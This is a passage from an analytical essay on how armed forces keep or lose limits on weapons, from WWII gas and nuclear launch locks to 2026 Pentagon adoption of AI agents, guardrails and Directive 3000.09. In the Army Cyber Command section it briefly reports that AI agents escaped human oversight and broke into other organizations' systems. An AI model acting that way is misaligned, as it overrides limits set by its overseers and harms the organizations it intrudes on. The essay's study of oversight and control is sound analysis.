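The limit on gas seemed the least likely of the three to hold. Armies had used gas throughout the second half of the First World War, and by late 1938 the British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas but not making or storing it, and many governments reserved the right to use it in retaliation. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

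Deterrence is the usual explanation for the restraint that followed. Both sides had stocks, and both publicly threatened to retaliate or were known to be able to. German chemists had also discovered nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything the Allies had, and German factories made about 12,000 tons of one of them, tabun. In 1943 Otto Ambros, an industrial chemist, advised Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. That mistaken advice may have helped deter Hitler.

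The use of gas elsewhere supports this explanation. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan used gas many times in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, and the law alone did little to protect them.

Deterrence does not explain everything, though. In the summer of 1940 Britain had good reason to fear gas attacks on its cities, but General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas first if the Germans landed. One of his staff objected that this would give up a moral advantage, while Churchill supported the preparations. In 1944 Churchill asked the military chiefs to consider gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against it. By the spring of 1945 Japan had almost no way to retaliate against the United States. General George Marshall, the U.S. Army's chief of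 staff, suggested using gas against the last Japanese defenders on the islands, but the Army never did.

Legro attributes the restraint on gas to what armies had prepared to do. Most officers disliked gas and had not included it in their plans for attack. Gas depends on the wind and contaminates ground that the attacker then has to cross. The German army wanted to advance quickly and still relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, which were hard to protect from gas. The aircraft and crews for bombing cities already existed, but an officer who proposed gas in 1940 or 1944 had to argue for new stocks, new training and a slower advance.

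Deterrence, dislike and lack of preparation all favored restraint in Europe, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. Deterrence seems necessary to explain Hitler's restraint, since he had no moral objection to killing with gas. (The restraint applied only to the battlefield, and Germany murdered millions of people in the Holocaust, many of them with gas.) Lack of preparation probably explains more about the British and American chiefs in 1944 and 1945.

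Gas is also an imperfect example of a limit that survived a weapon's adoption, because by 1939 the armies that refrained from using it had largely stopped treating it as a normal weapon. Limits failed for the submarine and the bomber, which were central to how their services expected to fight.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

For nuclear weapons, engineers tried a different approach and built a limit into the weapon itself. A permissive action link is a coded switch that blocks the electrical signals that arm the weapon until someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters holds the code, so the crew can't use the weapon without permission. Designers put the switch deep inside the weapon so that anyone trying to bypass it would probably have to damage the weapon.

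The early locks used four-digit codes. A person who tried one of the 10,000 combinations every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks use longer codes and disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts.

Congress did much to bring about the locks. In late 1960, members of its atomic energy committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. Commanders there got something in return for accepting the locks, which answered the objection to keeping weapons ready on allied bases.

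Many other commanders resisted. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls their difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, and a device that serves one aim can weaken the other. A lock might jam, or a Soviet attack might kill the people who held the codes. Submariners added that messages do not reliably reach a submerged boat. The U.S. Navy's missile submarines had no comparable outside control until 1997. Some officers also took the locks as an insult. When British officials considered similar devices, the Royal Navy objected to any suggestion that its officers might disobey orders.

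These objections had some merit. A government that fears its weapons will not work after a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early, which is also dangerous.

A lock also works only if its code is protected. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later studied nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros. By his account, the crews' checklist told them to make sure the panel showed only zeros, and the codes stayed that way until 1977. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had pressed for the locks, was shocked when Blair told him.

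The Air Force denies it. *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014 that the service had told Congress that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman. Blair had first-hand experience and no obvious reason to invent such a detail, but outsiders cannot check his memory against procedures that were secret. Even on his account the missiles had other protection, since a normal launch required two officers in one control center to act together with a second crew elsewhere. (The lock was also part of the launch system and not inside the warhead, so it was not strictly a permissive action link.)

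If Blair is right, civilians believed for more than a decade that a safeguard was working when its operators had switched it off. That would be a more complete failure than the submarine rule, because people could later read the orders that ended that rule.

### Sagan on accidents and learning

Locks stop people from using a weapon without permission, but they do much less against accidents and false alarms, which Scott Sagan studied in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Sagan compared two theories about organizations that run hazardous technology. High reliability theory holds that they can run it very safely if their leaders make safety a priority, add backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another.

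Sagan found many more close calls in American nuclear forces than he had expected. The forces had seemed a good case for high reliability because they had money, discipline and strong reason to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for war instead. Pilots were starting down the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons when an officer drove out to stop them.

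The alarm system was a precaution, but it caused the danger in that incident, since no pilot would have moved without it. Perrow's theory predicts this, because each added safeguard is another part that can fail in an unexpected way. Sagan also found that during the crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana worked around safeguards to get the first Minuteman missiles ready, and as a result could launch them on their own. This finding makes Blair's later claim about the zeros somewhat easier to believe.

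The organizations often learned little from such incidents. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone was running a test tape when a real satellite appeared over the horizon. In November 1979, data from a training exercise again got into the warning system and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Sagan gives several reasons for this failure to learn: the cause of a near miss is often unclear, leaders would rather blame operators than procedures, operators who expect blame leave things out of their reports, and secrecy keeps units from hearing about each other's mistakes.

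Defenders of high reliability can answer that somebody caught every one of these errors, which is what backups are for. The military also changed its practices after accidents. When a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 and scattered plutonium over the ice, the Air Force ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons. However, it had kept flying them for two years after a similar crash in Spain. Sagan's evidence does not show how likely a catastrophe was, but the absence of one, like the space shuttle's early successes, was poor evidence that the safeguards worked.

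### What the surviving limits had in common

Limits held most often where they barely restricted what a force wanted to do. This was true of gas in Europe and, for a while, of British submarines. But that can change suddenly. The American submarine force did not want to hunt merchant ships until the United States was at war with Japan, an island empire that depended on them.

A limit is also more likely to survive if it is simple. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that both sides can recognize "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much and where. Chamberlain's "reasonable care" raised similar questions, so each step toward area bombing could pass for a small adjustment. A requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, a phrase common in rules on autonomous weapons, is closer to "reasonable care" than to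 "no gas". But clarity is not enough. The submarine rule was clear, but it was nearly impossible to obey while using the weapon effectively, which gave captains and admirals a reason to treat it as unrealistic.

Fear of retaliation preserved the limit on gas but not the limit on bombing, where each side used the other's raids as an excuse to break it. The difference may be that both sides were already bombing some targets, so there was no first use to avoid.

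Civilian control of a weapon has a mixed record too. Civilians insisted on the locks on nuclear weapons in Europe, which kept crews from using the weapons without authorization. But civilians also approved area bombing, so their control preserves a limit only as long as they want it.

The history shows when these limits held or failed, and often who made the decision. Which conditions mattered most is an inference from three interwar prohibitions and one nuclear arsenal, and applying them to AI agents is a further inference. If both inferences hold, an army that relies on agents for its daily work is closer to Dönitz's position than to that of a general who had never planned to use gas. If its officers must read every resupply request before it goes out, and the agent is useful mainly because it is fast, the rule is under the same kind of pressure as the London Protocol was.

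A technical lock might help. The army could configure the agent so that it can't send a request without a code that only a reviewing officer holds, and let only people outside the brigade change that setting. Inspectors would still need to check how the brigade handles the codes during a busy week, since a reviewer who gives the code to the logistics staff would defeat the lock, much as Blair says Strategic Air Command did.

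## How are armed forces working out what AI agents are for?

American soldiers, analysts and network defenders already work with AI agents, but their services have not agreed on what an agent is. Some officers regard it as a tool and hold its user responsible for the result. Others want to treat it as a subordinate that receives a mission and decides how to carry it out. The choice affects safety norms because a commander who trusts a subordinate does not approve each step in advance.

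During 2026 the Pentagon also created new projects and careers and began to form a new command. Most of this was for drones. Its manuals are changing more slowly, so the United States is still somewhere between scattered trials and rival concepts for agents.

### Smaller staffs with agents

One proposal is to rebuild the military staff, the officers who gather information, write plans and turn a commander's decisions into orders. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the American staff system dates back to Napoleon and is too slow for a war with China. They want smaller staffs with AI agents that combine intelligence reports, refine threat assessments and recommend actions. They say AI is already cutting the time decisions take from days to minutes.

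In their report, Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs, the Networked, Relational and Adaptive models, and find the Adaptive one the most effective and resilient. In that model, officers and agents continually revise the plan and keep a range of options ready for the commander. They also conclude that small staffs with agents produce better options faster than large traditional staffs.

Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells such software to the armed forces, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the research. The report is therefore partly a vendor's case for its product. Its claim about small staffs may still be right, but it needs confirmation from people with no commercial interest in it.

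The proposal's fallback plan is also weak. The authors expect China to attack American decision networks with cyber operations, jamming and long-range strikes, and they want officers to take over if the networks fail. Those officers would have to do the agents' work by hand during an attack, with fewer colleagues than a staff has now and probably less practice. This is close to Kuo's warning about services that give up an old capability before they know whether the new one works. The report recommends hardened networks and better education in AI, but neither would replace the missing staff.

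### Tool or subordinate?

Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that agents should be treated as subordinates. As a hobby, Nichols runs dozens of agents at home on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis. The agents look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it before resellers do, and they keep working when Nichols is out of reach. Nichols leads them by mission command, the American military's term for stating a purpose and letting subordinates choose the method. German commanders gave orders in much the same way in 1940.

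Nichols wants the Pentagon to put agents under named commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that the units control. A unit would judge an agent by its record on particular tasks, because agents' abilities are uneven. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who knew only an agent's average performance would probably give it some tasks it does badly.

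The official American position is closer to the tool view. Lacdan (2026) reports in *LANPAC 2026* that Army leaders at a May 2026 symposium in Honolulu presented AI as empowering commanders. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, give a fuller argument based on the Army's distinction between the art of command, which covers judgment and leadership, and the science of control, which covers procedures and information systems. They think that agents can help with control, but that mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding, which a commander can't have with software.

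Both sides agree that the commander must be responsible for every risk, and Nichols accepts that an order makes a person answerable but not an agent. They disagree about what a person has to do before the agent acts. If the brigade's logistics agent is a tool, an officer reads each resupply request. If it is a subordinate, the commander might let it order fuel up to a fixed amount without asking, forbid it to order ammunition, and review its record every week.

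The second arrangement could be quite safe if the limits are sensible and somebody reads the record. But a home laboratory is weak evidence for it, because Nichols only loses some money if an agent buys a bad graphics card, and no enemy is trying to deceive the agents. The analogy with people also fails when a supplier updates the model. Last year's test results may be a poor guide to how this month's agent behaves, whereas a sergeant who qualified last year is still the same person. Nichols prefers models that units control, which would partly address this problem because the unit would decide when the model changes.

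Other writers object to both views. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop judgment through practice, so even a tool can erode it. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which staffs using the same models all miss the same things. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, expects AI to make war move faster than people can think, which would make a commander's prior statement of intent decisive. If Lacey is right, nobody could approve each action in the fastest fighting. But a fuel request can usually wait ten minutes for approval, so an army could reasonably treat its agents as subordinates in air defense and as tools in logistics.

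### Two exercises with a language model

Wilcox and Metcalf base part of their argument on two exercises in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI product. In the larger game, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In the larger game, on 18 July, students on a course for Army staff officers at the U.S. Army War College planned operations in the Pacific. Because of problems in earlier experiments, the instructors discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

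The student had the plan, the time and a colleague pointing out the mistake, and still deferred to the software. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over contrary evidence. Officers could defer to the software in the same way, even under the rule that they must read each resupply request.

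In the other exercise, on 1 July, new Army strategists had to recommend an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first one. But an instructor noticed that neither the students nor Donovan had mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf infer that language models can't reason about something absent from both their instructions and their training.

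That inference is too strong. The training data of any large model contains a great deal about Taiwan, so the omission more likely came from how the scenario and the students framed the question. The students missed Taiwan too, and the article does not report that anyone asked Donovan what they had overlooked. It also gives no results for a comparable team without the software, so readers can't tell whether Donovan made the planning worse. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence anecdotal. (They also disclose that ChatGPT and Gemini helped them write the article.)

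GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably handle the resource limits better. Earlier tests with the staff of U.S. Army North had found similar models unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges, and those faults may fade as well. The student's deference is unlikely to go away by itself, because people have more reason to trust a better model and so may check it less.

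Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they ask the software, and that instructors deliberately make models fail in front of students. Both recommendations require few resources, and the second resembles the practice at Newport, where players looked for the point at which an idea stopped working.

### GenAI.mil and the January strategy

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial AI models. Nichols reports that it reached 1.5 million users in its first six months, about half of the roughly three million people it is meant to serve. That is very fast adoption for any military system. But the count does not show how often users return, or how many use agents rather than only asking a chatbot to tidy up an email. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, sees little sign of automation in the daily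 work of action officers, the staff who prepare papers and coordinate decisions at the Pentagon.

Both observations are probably accurate, and they fit Horowitz's theory, which predicts that cheap, undisruptive uses will spread first. Giving everyone a chatbot threatens no one's position, but automating the coordination of papers would change who gets to comment on them.

In January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a strategy whose main projects include work on AI agents. One, Agent Network, will build agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to Breaking Defense. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, Enterprise Agents, will put agents into office work and logistics and produce a standard playbook for using them,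 according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

That playbook could become the first real doctrine for something like the brigade's logistics agent, though nobody calls it doctrine. It would come from the managers of a software project, and the Army's doctrine writers, who have procedures for collecting lessons from units, might have no part in it.

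The strategy also puts strong pressure on projects to move quickly. Project leaders must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the Pentagon's research chief, and users must demonstrate each project within six months. Each service and major command had 30 days to name at least three more projects that would follow quickly. Monthly reviews can expose failures early, but they probably favor new features over precautions, because precautions give a leader little to show.

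### Army Cyber Command's agents

The clearest American example of agents as subordinates is at Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks adversaries' networks. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, describes the command's Task Force Lexington, which began in April 2026 with a colonel and nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians. The task force started with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer. By October it had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support.

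The agents train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. People check their work, retrain them and gradually let them into the Army's real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said his staff treat each agent "just like a human operator" who is new to the job and may do only a little at first. He said none of the agents had strayed. In the longer term, he said, the plan is to write guardrails based on what people have learned about network operations and then "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

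The plan is more careful than the drift Vaughan described at NASA, because the command intends to decide on each reduction in precautions. But an agent's good record justifies more freedom only if its next task resembles the last one. An agent that has behaved well in a sandbox has not yet faced an intruder trying to manipulate it. The precautions are also meant to be temporary, and Eubank did not say which ones would stay however well the agents perform. A list of those would be better evidence of a lasting norm than the number of precautions now in place.

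The Army is buying agents from industry as well. Its Project Griffin will assemble a collection of agents for network defense. More than 100 companies applied, and the Army had narrowed them to two by mid-October. Agents from leading AI companies have recently escaped human oversight and broken into other organizations' systems, but officials say that adversaries already use the technology and that it is too powerful to leave unused.

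### "How the Army Fights"

The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) shows how little of this activity has reached the Army's general account of war. According to Peck's *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026), General Christopher LaNeve's staff published the 46-page guide in October. The guide organizes land warfare into four elements: Convergence, Strike, Close Battle and Endurance.

The guide's account of modernization lists AI with robotics, autonomous systems and defenses against drones, all of which "must reach formations at scale", along with the command arrangements and supplies to support them. This treats AI as equipment to distribute. None of the three chapters or nine annexes is about AI or agents. The annexes cover topics such as homeland defense and partnerships, but the guide has no obvious place to address who commands an agent and what it may do without asking.

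The foreword says that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time for decisions, so the Army must "sense, decide, move, and strike faster". A few lines later it calls war a human contest of wills and stresses soldiers' judgment. Commanders could cite the demand for speed to support letting agents send their own requests, or the emphasis on judgment to support having an officer read them.

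The guide is a statement of direction that precedes doctrine, and LaNeve tells the Army to reflect it in training, education and manuals. The omission of agents may be deliberate, since a detailed rule would soon be outdated. But an army that treats AI as equipment will probably delay the reorganization it needs to benefit from a general-purpose technology.

Doctrine for drones is further along than doctrine for AI agents. In the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*, officials describe a forthcoming manual on the tactical use of small drones and explain how such specialized manuals lead them to reconsider the broader ones. Stenson (2026) reports in *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* that the doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth have also begun using generative AI to publish faster. That may reduce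 the time spent writing, but much of the delay comes afterwards, while instructors teach the new doctrine and units practise it.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some things that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Hegseth wants it to both buy and use equipment, so that operators and engineers can change a design quickly.

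A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the schedule.

| Target date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers over buying and its service-like authorities |
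| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, but the team's memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate whatever authorities are available. The Pentagon could therefore start the command without legislation, though a later secretary could undo it more easily than a command created by law.

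The command deals mainly with drones, and its approved mission refers to "unmanned capabilities". A drone is a vehicle that a person often flies remotely, while an AI agent is software, and most agents will never control a weapon. The two overlap when an agent steers drones or assigns them targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons should cover such software as well as the drone.

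No single office is responsible for all military agents. The Pentagon's AI office runs the January projects, Army Cyber Command runs its own agents, and the new command will have the drones and perhaps the agents that direct them. The three could write different rules about when a person must approve an action. One would expect this problem with a general-purpose technology, and creating a command for its most visible use does not solve it.

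### The Army's command and the new careers

The Army followed Hegseth within a day. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, but the order did not specify a leader, location or starting date (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Less than two weeks later, the Army said it had created the command by redesignating Futures and Concepts Command. A three-star general will lead it, and it will start with autonomous artillery, watercraft, armored reconnaissance and obstacle breaching, according to *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command* (Lawrence 2026). The other services will also create component commands (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

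The Army's new careers in robotics and drones may outlast its new headquarters. On 2 October, ten warrant officers, technical specialists ranking between sergeants and commissioned officers, graduated as the first robotics technicians (job code 390A). Their 19-week course covered coding, AI skills, drones, ground robots and electronic warfare (Lawrence, 2026, *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*). They will advise commanders at brigade level and above on using robots. The Army also trains about 30 soldiers a week as drone specialists, job code 15X (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*). Telle's order opened both jobs to all suitable Army units (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*).

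In *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026), a senior warrant officer explains that Special Forces leaders made robotics a separate job because they had concluded that it "cannot be an additional task" for soldiers who already have a demanding job. The same reasoning applies to checking an agent's work. The Army opened a career field for AI officers at the end of 2025, but those officers build and introduce AI systems, and an officer who reads an agent's resupply requests still does so as an additional task.

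### China and Ukraine

Chinese military writers expect what they call "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI supports most functions, including command. AI appeals to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) partly because the PLA doubts its own commanders. For years, PLA newspapers have published complaints about officers who can't judge a situation or make a decision, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Software that advises a weak commander is therefore worth more to the PLA than to an army with recent combat experience.

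In October 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. The speed is plausible, but the university's claim is not evidence that the assessments were good or that military units use the system. The Communist Party insists on close control of the armed forces, which makes it hard to delegate decisions to a machine. In 2024 researchers at a People's Liberation Army college described an "AI commander" that ran whole simulated campaigns, but they kept it in the laboratory. China's armed forces may well end up relying on agents heavily for advice while giving them little authority.

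Ukraine's approach began at the front line, with volunteers and individual units buying and modifying commercial drones early in the war. The government made unmanned systems a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. Units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and exchange the points for new equipment, so resources quickly go to whatever works. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found in March 2025 that people still chose the targets and that AI mostly took over single tasks, such as guiding a drone through the last stretch of its flight after jamming had cut the pilot's link.

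Ukraine offers good evidence about adapting drones under fire, but much less about agents that plan or manage. Hegseth concludes from its experience that no single type of drone wins wars and that a force needs a system built to adapt, which seems right. But Ukraine built much of its system from the bottom up, while the American response began with a four-star headquarters. The points scheme also has a drawback, because it rewards confirmed hits but gives a unit nothing for rightly calling off a strike.

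### Bureaucracy or competition?

The competitive account explains the timing and the money fairly well. Drones had transformed the war in Ukraine, and for the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. Routine is hard to credit for a more than 200-fold increase. American officials also refer constantly to foreign adversaries, but they do so to justify almost any request, so their speeches are weaker evidence than the budget.

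Domestic rivalry also played a part. In April Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command", a headquarters under an existing one. In early June the Senate proposed a robotics combatant command. About three weeks later, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*, Hegseth gave a single office authority over nearly all drone programs. In September he announced a full combatant command. This sequence fits Gallo's finding that defense organizations often act first to keep control, though it doesn't prove that the Senate caused the change.

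Posen's theory fits this case better than it fit Gallo's. Hegseth, a civilian secretary, forced the change and put outsiders in charge. Project Agincourt's chief executive, Owen West, is a Marine veteran who traded energy at Goldman Sachs. Its chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is an enlisted Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth. Strasiser is a very clear example of Posen's maverick, because he directs work across the four-star commands as a senior chief petty officer.

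The services' response looks more bureaucratic. The Army renamed an existing command and kept its subordinate organizations. Each service will have a component command, so the services will stay involved in whatever Autonomous Warfare Command does. They may lose more control over purchasing. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* tells the services to follow one office's direction on buying drones and lets that office enforce common technical standards. Those standards could matter for safety because they may determine whether every system has a point at which a person can intervene.

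The bureaucratic account better explains how armed forces have used software agents so far. The United States, China and Ukraine all face serious rivals, but each is fitting AI into its existing command habits. The evidence is thin, though, because outsiders can see what an army announces far more easily than what its staff officers do day to day.

Later events would help decide between the two accounts. If the war in Ukraine ends or relations with China improve, a program driven by threat should shrink, while one with its own headquarters and careers should survive. Promotions would help too. Rosen thinks lasting change requires a path to the top, and neither of the new drone careers provides one yet, because warrant officers and enlisted drone specialists can't become generals without leaving their specialties. Project Agincourt's directions to the services on robotics careers, which had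 a target date of 4 December, may show whether the Pentagon intends to create such a path.

It would also be telling if a large headquarters cut its staff as Jensen and Strohmeyer propose. Officers have strong reasons to resist such a cut, and rivals can't easily see how many people work in an American headquarters, so a cut would suggest that competition had overcome the officers' resistance.

Army Cyber Command's guardrails are probably the best test case for safety norms. If the command records when and why it relaxes each one, historians could later see whether the change followed a successful test or an enemy attack. If the command relaxes them soon after foreign attacks, regardless of its own test results, competition is setting the limits. If it keeps a guardrail through such attacks because its own operators insist on it, the bureaucratic account is right.

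## Which rules on human judgment are armed forces keeping, and which are they changing?

Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required designers to build autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States appears to have kept the wording of this central requirement so far, but in 2026 the Trump administration ordered a rewrite of the directive. The administration also told AI suppliers to let the armed forces use their models for any lawful purpose.

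Armies usually write doctrine after years of trials, but the Pentagon wrote this rule before it had most of the weapons the rule covers. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there are still no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ash Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or accidental attacks. Such failures could have causes including human error, coding mistakes and enemy hacking.

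The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if a person can watch it and stop it.

The sentence on human judgment applies to all of these weapons, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars on its own. An officer could exercise judgment before launching one by choosing an area with no civilian radars and setting a time limit. The directive doesn't define "appropriate levels", so people can disagree about whether that is enough. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was left open on purpose because the right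 level depends on the circumstances.

Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, since it includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

The other requirements are more specific. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to turn it off.

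Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they reach the troops. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

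Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment.

The 2023 revision of the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the review and a working group to help officials through it, but Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, worked on the update as a Pentagon official. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted much more, including a treaty. It pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers. Congress later legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

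Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review works. The department has said little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. A review that has never rejected a weapon might have encouraged designers to be careful or might have been a formality.

### Which software agents does it cover?

Most military AI agents fall outside the directive because it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The table shows how the 2023 text applies to four kinds of software.

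| Use of the software | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Drafting a brigade's resupply requests | No, because the agent is not a weapon system |
| Defending or attacking computer networks | No, because cyber capabilities are excluded |
| Recommending targets to an officer | Unclear, because the software may not count as part of a weapon system |
| Choosing targets for armed drones and ordering attacks | Probably, if officials treat the software and the drones as one weapon system |

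So the directive doesn't require an officer to read the brigade's resupply requests, and it doesn't cover Army Cyber Command's agents. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply more widely. One of the five requires that people be able to turn off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles don't come with a review like the one for weapons.

The third and fourth uses are the most contentious. CSIS argues that the directive already defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so software that selects targets and directs drones against them should count as one. Otherwise officials might review each drone carefully but never review the software that directs a thousand of them. This argument is persuasive for software that orders attacks, but CSIS also proposes covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, that might include a logistics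 agent that sends fuel to a tank battalion, and three senior officials could not review every such agent.

### "Any lawful use"

Until 2026, some limits on military AI came from suppliers' terms of use. In January, the Department of War ordered its officials to remove those limits. Its AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. It also required the department to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

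Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) explains that under the strategy, AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force. But the strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, so commanders could disagree about whether a stricter standard still applied to autonomous weapons.

The strategy also changed how officials are supposed to weigh risks, telling them that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it, though nothing public shows that it has.

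In the strategy, the department also orders the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, which is hard to reconcile with careful testing. If a weapon used such a model, a new version might change the weapon's algorithms enough to require a new senior review, and three officials would struggle to complete a serious review every few months. They could decide that most updates are not substantial enough to need one, but it would be safer to keep the old model in weapons while offices get the new one.

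### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected the new contract terms, which would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

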